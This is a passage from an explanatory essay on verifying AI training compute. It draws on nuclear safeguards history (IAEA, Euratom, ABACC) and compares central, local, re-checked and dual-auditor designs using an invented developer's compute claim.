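A nuclear plant's material balance is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If the error in its yearly balance is typically 1%, that is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. With a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors relying on this balance alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if at least about 263 kilograms were missing. Compute accounting also gets harder as a developer's fleet of chips grows, because the same percentage error covers more compute.

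Inspectors therefore supplement the yearly balance with seals, cameras and more frequent checks to show that nobody has moved material without recording it. The equivalent for compute would be tamper-evident logs and meters on the chips.

In Europe, two inspectorates check the same nuclear material. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has had its own inspectors since the late 1950s, before the treaty that requires most countries to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom's members didn't see why they needed a second set. The Soviet Union objected that if Euratom did the job alone, Western Europe would be inspecting itself. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but must also take independent measurements.

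In practice, inspectors from both organisations often did the same work at the same plants. In 1992 they agreed on a "new partnership approach" to share equipment and, where possible, use one inspector for each job instead of two. Each organisation still draws its own conclusions. Sharing saves money but makes those conclusions less independent, since an error in a shared instrument or measurement would affect both.

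Brazil and Argentina ended a long nuclear rivalry in 1991 by creating a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each inspector understands the technology and has a national interest in catching any cheating by the other country. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA then signed an agreement under which both agencies inspect, avoid unnecessary duplication and reach separate conclusions. A similar arrangement for AI would have one developer's engineers inspect a rival's cluster. These engineers would be hard to fool, but the rival would fear for its trade secrets.

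A second inspectorate doesn't settle disputes over secrets either. In 2004 Brazil screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, and the IAEA negotiated for months before accepting limits on what its inspectors could see. Inspectors could still verify the uranium that went in and came out. A compute auditor might accept similar limits and measure a cluster's power and data traffic without seeing the model.

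Safeguards have also missed undeclared activity. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site. The IAEA later developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Two inspectorates that both work from the operator's declaration could both miss activity that the operator leaves out.

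### An international agency for AI

Several people have proposed an international body for AI modelled partly on the IAEA. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, wrote that the most advanced projects would probably eventually need such a body. The body would cover projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems and require audits. They thought tracking compute and energy use would help a great deal.

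Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a more distributed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Countries would supervise their own developers, and the organisation would check that each country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Because the organisation would audit national auditors, it would see compute records only indirectly, and a weak national regulator could pass on a wrong total without anyone abroad noticing.

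*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of international regimes for trade, the environment and security to examine whether the world should have a central AI body. A central organisation would have more political power and avoid duplicated effort, and countries could take part without following many separate forums. But it might be slow to change and hard to replace if it worked badly. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many do.

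They concluded that a well-designed central body that dealt with a coherent set of issues could help, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than having none. They expected governance to stay fragmented for some time and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to coordinate by themselves. The paper is about making policy and contains no evidence on whether central or local auditors measure more accurately. Its warning about brittle institutions still applies to auditors, because a central body might take years to change a poor counting method.

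Governments have not created such an agency. The United Nations' advisory body on AI considered the idea in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but decided not to recommend one for the time being. An international agency would need national bodies to collect most of its evidence, as the IAEA relies on national accounts of nuclear material, so designing national audits comes first.

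### One compute claim under four designs

The invented developer with 30,000 chips shows how these designs could lead to different results. Its run lasted 90 days, and the developer claims a utilisation of 40% and a total of 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Suppose that a published rule says repeated calculations don't count, and that the truth includes two complications:

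- The developer's dashboard shows 45% utilisation, because it includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.
- A later stage of reinforcement learning used another 8% as much compute on a different cluster, where the developer had labelled the jobs "exploratory".

The correct total is 9.3 × 10^25 plus 8%, or about 1.01 × 10^26. The law covers the model, but only just.

With **a central body only**, the auditor receives the number of chips, the dates, the dashboard figure and the list of declared training jobs. It calculates 1.05 × 10^26 and concludes that the run passed the threshold. This is correct only because two mistakes partly cancel out, since the auditor has counted the repeated calculations and missed the reinforcement learning. When the developer sees the draft, it correctly points out the first mistake, which is the one it wants fixed. The auditor settles the dispute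 itself without hearing about the second mistake, lowers its figure to 9.3 × 10^25 and wrongly clears the developer.

Compute accounting might not have helped. At 40% utilisation, the reinforcement learning would take about 5 million chip-hours, or 2.4% of the capacity of the developer's 100,000 chips over the 90 days. A distant auditor could easily mistake that for time lost to crashes and idle chips.

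**Local auditor only.** The local auditor knows what the dashboard includes, and it has learned from the team that ran the "exploratory" jobs that some of them changed the final model. It can therefore reach a total of 1.01 × 10^26, which makes this the most accurate of the four designs if the auditor is willing to report what it knows. But that total is less than 1% above the 10^26 threshold. If the developer argues that a few of the jobs were research, the auditor can bring the total below the threshold by agreeing to leave out about a tenth of the stage. They would settle this in private, and outsiders would see only the final figure.

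**Local auditor with central re-checking.** The local auditor must submit its list of jobs and give a reason for each job it left out. The central body draws a sample of jobs and decides again from the original records whether each belongs on the list, without seeing the local auditor's answers. Suppose 1,000 jobs are labeled "exploratory" and 30 of them make up the missing stage. A random sample of 50 has about a 79% chance of including at least one of the 30. If those 30 jobs used a third of the exploratory chip-hours, a sample of 50 weighted by chip-hours would almost certainly include one.

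The re-checker could still fail to recognise what the job was, so it would need access to the local auditor and the engineers. It also can't sample a job that the developer never logged. If the two auditors disagree, the central body decides, and its decision can become a rule for other developers.

Suppose two auditors work independently. One uses the job records, accepts their labels, and gets a total of 9.3 × 10^25. The other uses saved checkpoints and finds that the last checkpoint of the declared run doesn't match the finished model, so some training must have happened afterwards. It asks for the records of that stage and gets a total of 1.01 × 10^26.

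Averaging the two auditors' figures would give 9.7 × 10^25 and wrongly clear the developer. The disagreement is more useful because it shows where to look. Neither auditor has authority over the other, so the rules would have to name in advance an arbitrator or a central body to compare the evidence and decide.

| Design | Total reached | Who sees the mislabelled jobs | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
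| Central body only | 1.05 × 10^26, then 9.3 × 10^25 | Nobody | The central body |
| Local auditor only | 1.01 × 10^26, or less if it is lenient | The local auditor | The auditor and the developer, in private |
| Local with central re-checking | 1.01 × 10^26, if the sample works | The local auditor, and probably the central body | The central body |
| Two independent auditors | 9.3 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 | The auditor that used checkpoints | Nobody, unless the rules name someone |

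If both independent auditors had started from the developer's job labels, both would have reported 9.3 × 10^25, with no dispute to settle.
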